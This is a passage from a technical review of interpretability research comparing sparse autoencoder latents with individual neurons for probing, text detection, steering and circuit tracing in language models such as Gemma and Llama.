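A researcher can look up what each latent in a sparse probe responds to, whereas a dense probe gives only a score. Both teams found errors in their data this way. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only their harmless examples included questions, so a probe could have learned to detect questions instead of harm. They corrected this and other differences before running the main experiment. The corrections also helped the dense probe, so the published scores understate how useful the SAE was to the project.

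Kantamneni and colleagues found that an SAE latent for punctuation could distinguish human text from ChatGPT's with an AUROC of 0.82. In that dataset, ChatGPT's texts were more likely to end with a full stop and human texts with a space. But the team could have found this without an SAE, because their dense probe also responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text.

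They also examined a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences on which it disagreed with the labels did look ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the labels. Logistic regression also identified many of these errors. But on the sentences with disputed labels, the single latent agreed with the language models most often, followed by a 128-latent probe and then logistic regression. This is probably because a probe fitted to wrong labels learns some of the mistakes, whereas the SAE learned its latent without labels.

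Dense probes can therefore reveal some of the same flaws, but the flaws are easier to find with latents. Many latents already have public descriptions, and a sparse probe separates several cues that a dense probe mixes into one score.

### Detectors that people can audit

The same property could make latents useful where people need to check a classifier's decisions. For example, teachers and journals may use detectors of AI-generated text to accuse people of cheating. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression to detect such text, using only latents whose automatic descriptions predicted their activations on new texts with a rank correlation of at least 0.7. An auditor can list the latents that contributed most to a decision, with their descriptions.

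The next table gives F1 scores out of 100 for two of these detectors, a conventional detector made by fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B, and one based on features of style and grammar. The first column covers familiar kinds of text, and the others new kinds.

| Detector | COLING, familiar | COLING, new set 1 | COLING, new set 2 | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma | 98.0 | 86.8 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Latents from the original Gemma | 91.0 | 94.2 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
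| Latents from the fine-tuned Gemma | 96.8 | 84.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |
| Style and grammar | 77.9 | 73.1 | 72.0 | 73.5 |

Latents from the original Gemma were less accurate than the fine-tuned detector on familiar text but more accurate on all three new sets. This advantage may come from the original model's activations rather than the SAE, because latents from the fine-tuned model did about as badly as that model on two of the new sets. A dense probe on the original model's activations would help settle this, but the main comparison does not include one. The experiment does show that a detector restricted to latents with fairly accurate descriptions can perform well, which is valuable if people must be able to challenge its decisions.

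### AxBench: detection and steering

Steering means changing a model's activations while it generates text, for instance to make it mention a chosen topic. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on 500 concepts, using two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts came from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each had a latent that was supposed to match it. For the methods that needed labels, a language model wrote 144 training examples per concept. The detection test included hard cases that used related words in a different sense.

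Difference-in-means, one of the simplest methods on raw activations, subtracts the average activation on examples without a concept from the average on examples with it. Researchers can detect the concept by projecting an activation onto the resulting direction, and steer the model by adding a multiple of that direction to its activations. To steer with an SAE, Wu and colleagues added a multiple of a latent's decoder direction.

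A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on its use of the concept, its relevance to the instruction and its fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer rated 2, 1 and 2 scores 3/(½ + 1 + ½) = 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. These are the averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
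| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Latent chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

ReFT-r1 is the team's own method, which uses labels to learn one direction for both detection and steering.

The SAEs' disadvantage in detection came mostly from the descriptions of their latents. When Wu and colleagues chose a latent using the training examples instead, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, close to that of the linear probe. They acknowledge that the published descriptions tend to focus on particular words and miss more abstract concepts, which accounts for at least part of the SAEs' poor results. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so the better-chosen latents had almost no advantage over word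 counts.

The methods rank differently on steering. Prompting did best by a wide margin. Difference-in-means beat both kinds of latent, but latents beat the linear probe. A direction that separates examples well does not necessarily steer well when added to the activations. The benchmark did not test single neurons.

### Choosing better latents for steering

Latents steer badly partly because researchers usually choose them by what activates them. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that few latents both respond to a set of words and make the model produce those words. One latent in Gemma 2 fired on the word "primary", but amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had just appeared. Another latent, which did not fire on words for hair, made the model write fluently about a girl's hair.

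They therefore gave each latent an output score by amplifying it on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measuring the resulting probability of the words its decoder direction should promote. On the AxBench concepts at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546. In AxBench, difference-in-means had scored 0.322 and prompting 1.075.

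The paper describes the improvement over AxBench as two- to threefold, but the filter accounts for only part of it. At this layer, other changes to the procedure raised the SAE score from AxBench's 0.191 to 0.293 before filtering. At layer 31, those changes raised it from 0.140 to 0.387, and the filter added 0.083. The filtered scores also exclude concepts whose latents have low output scores, while the other methods' scores cover all 500 concepts.

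A later test raises more doubt about the output-score filter. *From Input to Output* (2026) had a language model choose latents using descriptions of both what activates them and what they do to the output. The test measured average steering scores on Gemma 2 2B while varying the share of concepts the filters kept. The new method scored 30.5% higher than the output-score filter and 23.2% higher than no filter, which implies that the output-score filter was slightly worse than none.

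Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic descriptions with human labels. They matched latents in Gemma 2 9B to the tags users gave posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches per site after applying the output-score filter. For several sites, steering worked about as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, did in AxBench, although prompting was still better. This shows that AxBench underestimated what some latents can do. However, the method keeps only topics for which the SAE has a good latent, and prompting also scored higher on these simpler topics.

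Splitting may also cause researchers to miss useful latents. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) steered models with combinations of many latents, which they chose using labelled examples. They noticed that some latents with low selection scores pointed in a similar direction to a linear probe for the concept. They suspected these were fragments of split concepts, so they added latents whose directions were close to those of the top-ranked ones. The table gives success rates in percent for making text more positive or less toxic.

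| Steering method | Llama 2 7B, sentiment | Llama 2 7B, toxicity | Gemma 2 2B, sentiment | Gemma 2 2B, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 | 62.8 | 38.5 | 62.5 |
| Difference-in-means, raw activations | 45.0 | 67.9 | 42.5 | 70.8 |
| Linear probe direction | 47.6 | 71.4 | 44.8 | 63.5 |
| Difference-in-means, selected latents | 59.7 | 80.8 | 46.9 | 73.8 |
| Same, with neighbours added | 62.7 | 85.3 | 47.5 | 73.8 |

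Here the latents did better than the raw activations when both used the same kind of labels. The final steering vector is still a single direction in the raw activation space, so the SAE probably helped by filtering out irrelevant parts of the difference between the averages. But on a third task, about conflicting knowledge, raw difference-in-means was slightly better than every SAE method on Gemma.

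Adding neighbours usually helped, but often by only a point or two. This fits the idea that splitting had concealed useful latents. However, Liu and colleagues did not check whether the neighbours were parts of a single concept, and latents can have similar directions for other reasons.

Even a latent that clearly matches a concept may affect one output and not another, so its usefulness for steering depends on which output one wants to change. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that estimates the direction of neutrinos from flashes of light in Antarctic ice. The team's SAE had latents for properties such as brightness and signal quality, which they confirmed on separate data. Removing these latents barely changed the predicted direction, but a new output trained to estimate the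 error in each prediction did depend on some of them.

Steering can also have side effects. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that amplifying latents involved in refusal made a model more resistant to jailbreaks but worsened its performance on several benchmarks, even for safe prompts. With every method in AxBench, including those that used raw activations, stronger steering made answers less relevant to the instruction.

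## Tracing how a model computes an answer

To explain how a model reaches an answer, a researcher has to find the units that contribute to it and work out how they affect one another. People can follow the explanation only if it involves few units and they can tell what each one does. Comparisons of latents and neurons for this purpose have mostly counted how many of each an explanation needs.

### Circuits and how to score them

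A circuit is a small part of a model that accounts for one behaviour. Its nodes are units, such as neurons or latents, and its edges are the effects of some nodes on others. The same unit at two tokens usually counts as two nodes.

A common test behaviour is subject-verb agreement. A model should score "are" higher than "is" after "The parents", and "is" higher than "are" after "The parent". Let m be the score for "are" minus the score for "is". To measure how much a node affects m, a researcher can run the model on "The parents" but replace that node's value with its value from "The parent". This is an interchange intervention, and the resulting change in m is the node's indirect effect.

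A model has too many nodes to test one by one, so researchers estimate all the effects together from the gradient of m, which is the rate at which m changes with each node's value. The simplest attribution score is

(value on "The parents" − value on "The parent") × gradient of m.

A score based on the gradient at a single value can be badly wrong. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on "The parents" and 1 on "The parent", and it contributes its value to m, up to a maximum of 2. Changing the value from 3 to 1 lowers m by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the score is also zero. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points between 1 and 3. The average is ½, and multiplying it by the change of 2 in the neuron's value gives the correct score of 1.

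The nodes with the highest scores form the circuit C. To test it, researchers set other nodes to their average values over a dataset, which they call mean ablation. Let m(C) be the model's preference when only the circuit's nodes keep their real values, m(not C) the preference when only the circuit is ablated, m(M) the preference of the whole model, and m(∅) the preference when every node is ablated. Two scores follow:

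faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(not C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

If m(M) is 4.5, m(∅) is 0.5, m(C) is 4.1 and m(not C) is 0.9, then faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9 and completeness is 0.4/4 = 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a low completeness score is good, despite the name. Both scores are necessary because a model may have two mechanisms that can each produce "are" alone. A circuit with only one of them would be faithful, but ablating it would not stop the model from producing "are".

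### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits out of latents. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia 70M. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as its input vector had coordinates. They used four kinds of sentence, some with a distracting noun between subject and verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

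The team split each activation x into the SAE's reconstruction x̂ and the reconstruction error ε = x − x̂. Adding ε back leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. The error also becomes a node with its own attribution score, so a researcher can see how much of an answer depends on information the SAE missed. In these SAEs, the error made up 1 to 15% of the variance.

Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's preference for the right verb, whereas explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. Ablating a few latents eliminated the preference, even with every error node left in place, but hundreds of neurons had to be ablated for the same effect. Crowdworkers also rated the latents as easier to interpret than the neurons.

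Counting nodes makes the SAEs look better than they should, because each error node is an entire vector, which in this model means 512 numbers that nobody knows how to interpret. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that error nodes and neurons are not comparable, so they also tested circuits without error nodes. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did limited damage, but removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

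The circuit that the team studied by hand gave a plausible, readable account, but it too was far from a full explanation, with a faithfulness of only 0.21. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", the team kept 86 nodes so that people could label them all. These nodes suggest that the model detects whether the main subject is singular or plural, then promotes matching verbs. Other latents detect where the inserted clause starts and help carry the subject's number to the clause's end.

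A second experiment tested whether readable circuits are useful. The team trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the training labels perfectly. They found a circuit of 67 latents, examined what activated each one, and removed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. The table shows accuracy on biographies balanced by gender. On these, a classifier that ignores gender should predict gender only 50% of the time.

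| Classifier | Profession | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| 55 latents removed | 88.5% | 54.0% |
| 55 latents removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% |

The team could not choose neurons in the same way because almost none were interpretable. For the last row, they selected neurons using balanced labelled data, which the latent method did not need, and the neurons still did worse than the latents. This is good evidence that latents can make a circuit easier to edit.

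However, the neurons that Marks and colleagues used were coordinates of the vectors on which they trained the SAEs, and those vectors have no privileged basis. They did not include the hidden units inside the MLPs, which do have one, in the comparison.

### Hidden units instead of MLP outputs

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the agreement test with hidden MLP units included. They used the same four kinds of sentence and a much larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. For each kind, they found circuits using 300 sentence pairs and tested them on 40 others. The SAEs came from Llama Scope, a public collection, and had eight latents for each coordinate of the vectors. As in the original test, they let SAE circuits include error nodes.

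With integrated gradients, circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. A large difference is unsurprising because each active hidden unit affects thousands of output coordinates. In Llama 3.1 8B, each unit has 4,096 output weights. The MLP multiplies each unit's weights by its activation and adds the results across units to produce its output. A circuit made of output coordinates therefore needs many of them to capture what one unit did.

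The change removed most of the SAEs' advantage, though latents still gave somewhat smaller circuits. Much of the earlier gap therefore came from the choice of baseline. Arora and colleagues point out that later work on circuits had rarely used hidden MLP units as a baseline.

### How RelP assigns credit

To close the remaining gap, the team replaced integrated gradients with RelP (relevance patching), a method Jafari and colleagues developed at the same time. RelP runs the model as usual but computes gradients as if the model's nonlinear operations were linear, by holding part of each operation fixed at its value on the current input.

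| Operation | What it computes | What RelP holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | A vector divided by a measure of its size | The divisor |
| SiLU, the nonlinearity in Llama's MLPs | x × σ(x), where σ(x) lies between 0 and 1 | σ(x) |
| Attention | A weighted sum of information from earlier tokens | The weights |

SiLU shows why this helps. At x = −1.28, its output is about −0.28, the lowest point on the curve, so the ordinary gradient is zero. If a researcher measures contributions relative to zero, multiplying the input by this gradient gives a contribution of zero. With σ(x) fixed at 0.218, the gradient is 0.218, and −1.28 × 0.218 gives the full −0.28.

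Llama's MLPs need one more rule because each hidden value is the product of two numbers that both depend on the MLP's input. Suppose the two numbers are 2x and 3x, and x is 1. The product is 6, but its gradient is 12, so multiplying the input by the gradient counts the output twice. RelP halves gradients that pass through such a product. Arora and colleagues prove that with this rule the credit given to a layer's inputs adds up to its output. Integrated gradients can have the same property, but only by averaging many gradient calculations. The team used ten per example, while RelP needs one.

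With RelP, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which made neuron circuits about as small as SAE circuits. RelP also slightly improved circuits made of latents for MLP outputs, but not those made of residual stream latents. The final tests used the original model, so RelP's linear approximations affected only which neurons were chosen.

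These 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism. The test ablates other MLP units but leaves the attention layers running, and attention has to carry the subject's number to the end of a phrase such as "The secretaries near the cars". SAE circuits for MLP outputs are the fairest comparison because their test also leaves attention running. The test is harder for residual stream latents because the residual stream carries everything that passes from one layer to the next.

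In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, MLP activations again gave circuits about 100 times smaller than MLP outputs did. The paper calls them "competitive" with SAEs, a slightly weaker claim than for Llama. In the 2B model, circuits were about the same size with an SAE of about 65,000 latents as with one of 16,000. If the larger SAE had split the latents for singular and plural into many pieces, its circuits should have been larger, so splitting seems to have done little harm here.

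Researchers do not always have matched pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent", so the team also found circuits using only one sentence from each pair, measuring every node's contribution relative to zero. MLP activations still gave much smaller circuits than the alternatives, and RelP still did better than integrated gradients. However, the sentences came from the same templates, and the final scores still compared the two verb forms.

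RelP may be less of an advance for larger parts of a model. On a benchmark for identifying which attention heads and whole MLPs matter for a task, its average score of 0.08 only matched that of an older gradient method.

### From Dallas to Austin

Agreement involves little reasoning, so Arora and colleagues also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In earlier work from 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a different model answers such questions. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can contribute to the outputs of several layers, and found that the model represents Texas as an intermediate step.

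For the question about Dallas, the team used RelP to identify 257 neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They then chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups that match those in the Anthropic study: capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin".

In tests that multiplied the activations of each group's neurons by a number between −4 and 4, every group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. For most of a set of 50 questions, turning down a single neuron in the "say a capital" group made the model name the state instead of its capital.

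The match between the groups is weaker evidence than the interventions. The team already knew which six roles to look for, and among 257 neurons they had a good chance of finding a few that fit each one. The other 234 neurons are not in the diagram. Some of the chosen neurons also fit their roles only loosely. The automatic description of one "Dallas" neuron is mainly about Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron is described as responding to words ending in "un". But the interventions show that small groups of neurons can control separate steps of this answer, which researchers had expected to require learned latents.

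### The case for neurons

Arora and colleagues recommend trying neurons before learned dictionaries for three reasons. Neurons have no reconstruction error, so a neuron circuit contains no unexplained error nodes. They are part of the model, so they do not split or disappear when a researcher changes the dictionary size. They also require no extra training, so researchers can study any model immediately and follow its circuits during training.

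The first and last advantages are real, but the second is less clear because the model itself may spread one variable over many neurons. Whether a subject is singular or plural is one binary variable, yet the agreement circuit has about 200 neurons. Not all 200 represent the same thing, since some detect the subject and others promote particular verbs. Still, a single neuron may represent only a small part of a concept, as with a split latent.

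The experiments also don't show whether the neurons or the latents are more readable, because the paper did not have people or models rate both. If the neurons are harder to describe, a circuit of 200 neurons is no clearer than one of 200 latents. In earlier ratings, such as those by Bricken and colleagues, hidden MLP neurons were much less readable than latents.

A researcher has to interpret a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, which roughly doubles the work. The team examined a 500-node agreement circuit for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars". At the subject, the neuron with the highest score had an automatic description about the token "podem", which is Portuguese for "they can". The researchers noticed only by reading the examples that its negative activations often mark plural subjects in English. Its positive activations seem to follow plural verb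 forms in Spanish and Portuguese, though less cleanly. Other neurons had clearer roles, such as one that responds to plural nouns in several languages.

The connections between neurons add to the difficulty. The team needed about 100,000 connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons to reach 80% faithfulness. They say that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group and describe them.

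The direct comparison with SAEs covers four sentence templates for one grammatical rule. *Sparse Feature Circuits* used the same templates, so using them is a fair way to answer that paper, but they provide little evidence about other behaviour. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) therefore describes the result as holding "in some settings".

### Neurons on ordinary text

Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, have since looked for neuron circuits without choosing the tasks in advance. For *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. For each prompt, they found the five most influential hidden MLP units in every layer. They then grouped units that appeared together much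 more often than expected by chance.

They tested each group on new prompts, measuring how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. A group passed if the probabilities changed a lot when they removed it, but little when they kept it and removed nearly all other MLP units in the same layers. They always kept the few other units that are influential on a large share of all prompts.

One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Without this group, the model finished "Diagnostic services play an" with "crucial" instead of "essential". The team took 100 prompts on which the group passed the test, removed the other MLP units in those layers, and kept different subsets of the six. The changes below are measured as KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same.

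| Neurons kept | Average change |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The strongest one | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neurons largely duplicate one another, so removing them one at a time would suggest that none matters. Other groups work differently, and in one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the change from 0.05 to 7.37.

The method found thousands of groups, but a group of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer for only 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for randomly assembled groups. For 3.3% of prompts, a single group explained at least 12 layers. Most of the groups complete common phrases or make particular words less likely, and only 3.7% involve retrieving information or computing something.

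Neuron circuits are therefore not limited to templates, but nobody has shown that they can explain most of what a model does. The true share may be higher than 10%, since the method examines only the last token of a prompt and cannot place a neuron in two groups at the same setting. Shilov and colleagues did not run the same test on SAE latents, so it is unclear whether these would explain more prompts.

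Two other Goodfire publications make a broader case for neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and can study most neurons directly. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only some of its MLP units, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the selected experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

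They also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. In an easy test, another model used the descriptions to tell text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, they switched neurons off and replaced their strong activations with values predicted from the descriptions. This undid 73% of the damage that replacing strong activations could have undone. Better descriptions may therefore solve part of the problem that automatic labels created in the agreement circuits.

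*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Counting a group of neurons that processes every token raised the share kept in the model that Goodfire tested from 7.8% to about 18%.

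These figures are consistent with the 200 neurons for agreement because they cover everything a model needs to predict any next token, while an agreement circuit only has to explain a preference between two words. They suggest that fully explaining even one prediction would involve far too many neurons to read individually. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that the purpose of interpretability includes anticipating behaviour in unexpected situations, so the choice of test prompts matters.

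Neurons may seem incoherent partly because researchers describe them by what activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and about a Gospel writer. It adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, but its automatic description does not mention the name. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, though these mostly represent concepts related to the fact. A researcher can use a neuron like the "John" one to trace a computation, even if the texts that activate it seem unrelated.

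### When the effects of latents do not add up

Attribution scores each node separately, which is most useful if the nodes' individual effects add up to their joint effect. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested whether the effects of latents add up in this way. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one layer and removed different subsets of them, leaving everything else in place, including the reconstruction error. They recorded the model's behaviour for 256 subsets, fitted a formula that gives each latent a fixed effect, and used it to predict the behaviour for 128 other subsets.

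Their main measure is the share of variation that such a formula cannot explain. A hypothetical model might favour one answer by 2 points only when an object is both blue and square. An SAE could have separate latents for "blue" and "square", or one latent for "blue square".

| Latents kept | Preference, separate latents | Preference, one "blue square" latent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| "Blue" only | 0 | |
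| "Square" only | 0 | |
| All | 2 | 2 |

For the separate latents, the best additive formula gives each one an effect of 1 and predicts −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The average squared error is 0.25 and the variance is 0.75, so one third of the variance is unexplained. For the single latent, the unexplained share is zero.

Ma and colleagues tested six behaviours in each of three models, Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the latents with random rotations, which mix the contributions of the same 16 latents into 16 new directions without changing their sum. The unexplained share was lower for the latents in all 18 cases. For agreement in Mistral, the median unexplained share was 2% for latents and 12% for rotations. Latents are therefore better units for this purpose than arbitrary mixtures of the same latents.

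Additive formulas were usually good enough to rank the subsets by effect. The average rank correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.978, and adding a joint effect for each pair of latents raised it to 0.996. Agreement was also easier to explain than factual recall in all three models. Agreement, the behaviour researchers have used most to compare circuits, therefore favours methods that score nodes separately.

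Adding up individual effects worked much less well for steering. The team combined 16 published steering directions in Llama 3.1 8B and measured the effect on a test of 1,400 difficult questions. An additive formula left 64% of the variation unexplained, and including joint effects for pairs still left 39%. Someone who knows what each latent does when amplified alone may still be quite bad at predicting the effect of amplifying several together.

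The blue square example shows that composed latents can make a circuit look better than it is. A circuit with one "blue square" latent has fewer nodes, and its effects add up perfectly, but it hides how the model combines colour and shape, which may be what the researcher wanted to explain. A low unexplained share is therefore not evidence that latents match the model's own units.

Splitting can cause a circuit to leave out latents that matter, because researchers usually average attribution scores over a dataset. If a latent for plural subjects splits into ten, each active on a different tenth of the sentences, the fragments' effects cannot interact, but each fragment gets only about a tenth of the original score. Some may then fall below the threshold for inclusion in the circuit, and the circuit will fail on the sentences where they are active.

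Ma and colleagues did not test neurons, but the six neurons for "an" suggest that neuron effects are not always additive either. Removing any one of them does almost nothing, while removing all six changes the prediction completely.

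## How many learned features match a single neuron

Circuits of neurons may be nearly as small as circuits of latents because many latents are copies of neurons. These copies add little, since researchers could already study the neurons directly. A dictionary's value therefore depends on its other latents.

Most of the evidence comes from transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input. The neurons in these studies are hidden MLP units, and like transcoder latents, each has an encoder direction and a decoder direction.

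### Measuring a match

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski count a latent as matching a neuron if the cosine similarities between their encoder directions and between their decoder directions both exceed a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7. In the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma 3 4B, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so chance matches are very unlikely.

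A neuron's decoder direction is its set of output weights, but its encoder direction is less obvious. In recent models, a neuron's hidden value is φ(g) × u, where g and u are two different weighted sums of the MLP's input and φ is the nonlinearity. Most strong activations occur when g is large and positive, where φ(g) is close to g and the value is roughly g × u. The neuron then responds to inputs along the sum of its two input weight vectors if u is positive, and along their difference if u is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign of u.

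They also checked how well a neuron's activation predicts when a latent fires, for neuron-latent pairs with closely matching decoder directions. The median AUROC was about 0.98 or higher when the encoder directions also had a similarity above 0.7, but only 0.61 to 0.66 when they didn't. A neuron and a latent can therefore have almost the same effect but respond to different inputs, so comparing only decoder directions overstates the number of copies.

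In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, even latents that were a good match for a neuron fired only about a third as often as the neuron did. A neuron counted as active only when it was among the 32 strongest in the layer. These latents seem to keep a neuron's stronger activations and drop the weaker ones, which a researcher could also do with a simple threshold.

### Matches in 13 transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The table gives averages for eight of them, with a threshold of 0.7. "Activity" is the share of all latent activations that come from matched latents.

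| Model | Latents matched, later half of layers | Activity, earlier half | Activity, later half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.6% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.7% | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9.4% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.2% | 10% | 25% |

Matched latents make up a small part of most dictionaries but produce a large share of the activations, because on average they fire more than ten times as often as the others. For example, if a tenth of the latents fire ten times as often as the rest, they produce 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53%, of all activations.

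Shabalin and Piotrowski say that matched latents account for over half of the activity in late layers. This is true of seven of the 13 transcoders, going by the averages above. Their higher figures, up to 83%, come from a single layer two thirds of the way through each model and use a threshold of 0.6. In Gemma 3 4B, the share is near zero in the first layers and passes 50% around the middle. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic, and so less useful for a transcoder to copy.

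The share of matched latents also depends on the size of the dictionary. The Gemma 3 transcoders in the table all have about 262,000 latents. If every neuron had two matching latents, one for each sign, they would make up 7.8% of the dictionary for the 4B model and 16.4% for the 27B model, close to the observed shares. When the team trained TopK transcoders with 32,000 to a million latents on one layer, none had more than 14,200 matched latents, so most of the latents that a wider dictionary adds are not copies of neurons.

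The number of matches also depends partly on how researchers train the transcoder. When the team started each encoder direction at a neuron's direction instead of a random one, the share of latents with an encoder similarity above 0.5 rose from 11% to 92%, with only slightly worse reconstruction. The number of matches therefore doesn't directly measure how much of the layer's computation single neurons explain.

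### Which latents come back with a new seed

Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained from different random seeds share only some of their latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated this test with transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. In TopK transcoders with about 262,000 latents, 89% of matched latents had a close counterpart in a second training run, compared with about 3% of the rest.

The unmatched latents in these transcoders often stayed near their random starting directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48, while matched latents had moved almost completely away from theirs. This helps explain why the unmatched latents differ so much between runs.

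In JumpReLU transcoders of the same width, about 67,000 latents recurred in a second run, but only 13,000 matched a neuron. At least 54,000 of the stable latents were therefore not copies of neurons, and the paper does not explain what they are. Its claim that most stable latents are copies of neurons holds for most of its TopK transcoders but not for these. Many public transcoders, including Gemma Scope's, are JumpReLU.

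A further test compared how the transcoder's output and the MLP's output respond to small changes in the input. On a scale where 1 means the same response, the full transcoder scored about 0.3, the matched latents alone did equally well, and the unmatched ones scored about 0.05. Matched latents have an advantage almost by definition, because the MLP's response is a sum of contributions from single neurons. Unmatched latents could also have scored well if they had combined neurons in the right proportions, but they mostly did not.

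### Are the unmatched latents readable?

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compares the readability of matched and unmatched latents, which the later study does not. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues compared the decoder directions of a transcoder with those of the neurons in one layer of Gemma 2 2B, counting a similarity above 0.9 as a match and below 0.3 as no match. By this standard, 3.2% of the latents matched a neuron and 66% did not.

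One of the researchers then looked at the texts that activated a sample from each group and found a clear pattern in 46% of the matched pairs but only 18% of the unmatched neurons. For unmatched latents, the figure was 40% if the sample had 50 latents, or 47% if it had 43, which is the total of the published counts. Unmatched latents were thus about as readable as matched ones and much more readable than unmatched neurons. The samples are small, but they suggest that a transcoder adds readable units that a researcher would not find among the neurons.

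Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the best single latent and the best single neuron for each of 1,500 word pairs, such as "social security", in the early layers of Gemma 3 4B. The text that most strongly activated the chosen latent contained the pair in 75.6% of cases. The text that most strongly activated the chosen neuron almost never did, even though the best neurons could often distinguish texts with the pair from similar texts without it. However, the best single neuron did better on average than the best single latent in all nine comparisons on the 113 broader classification tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues.

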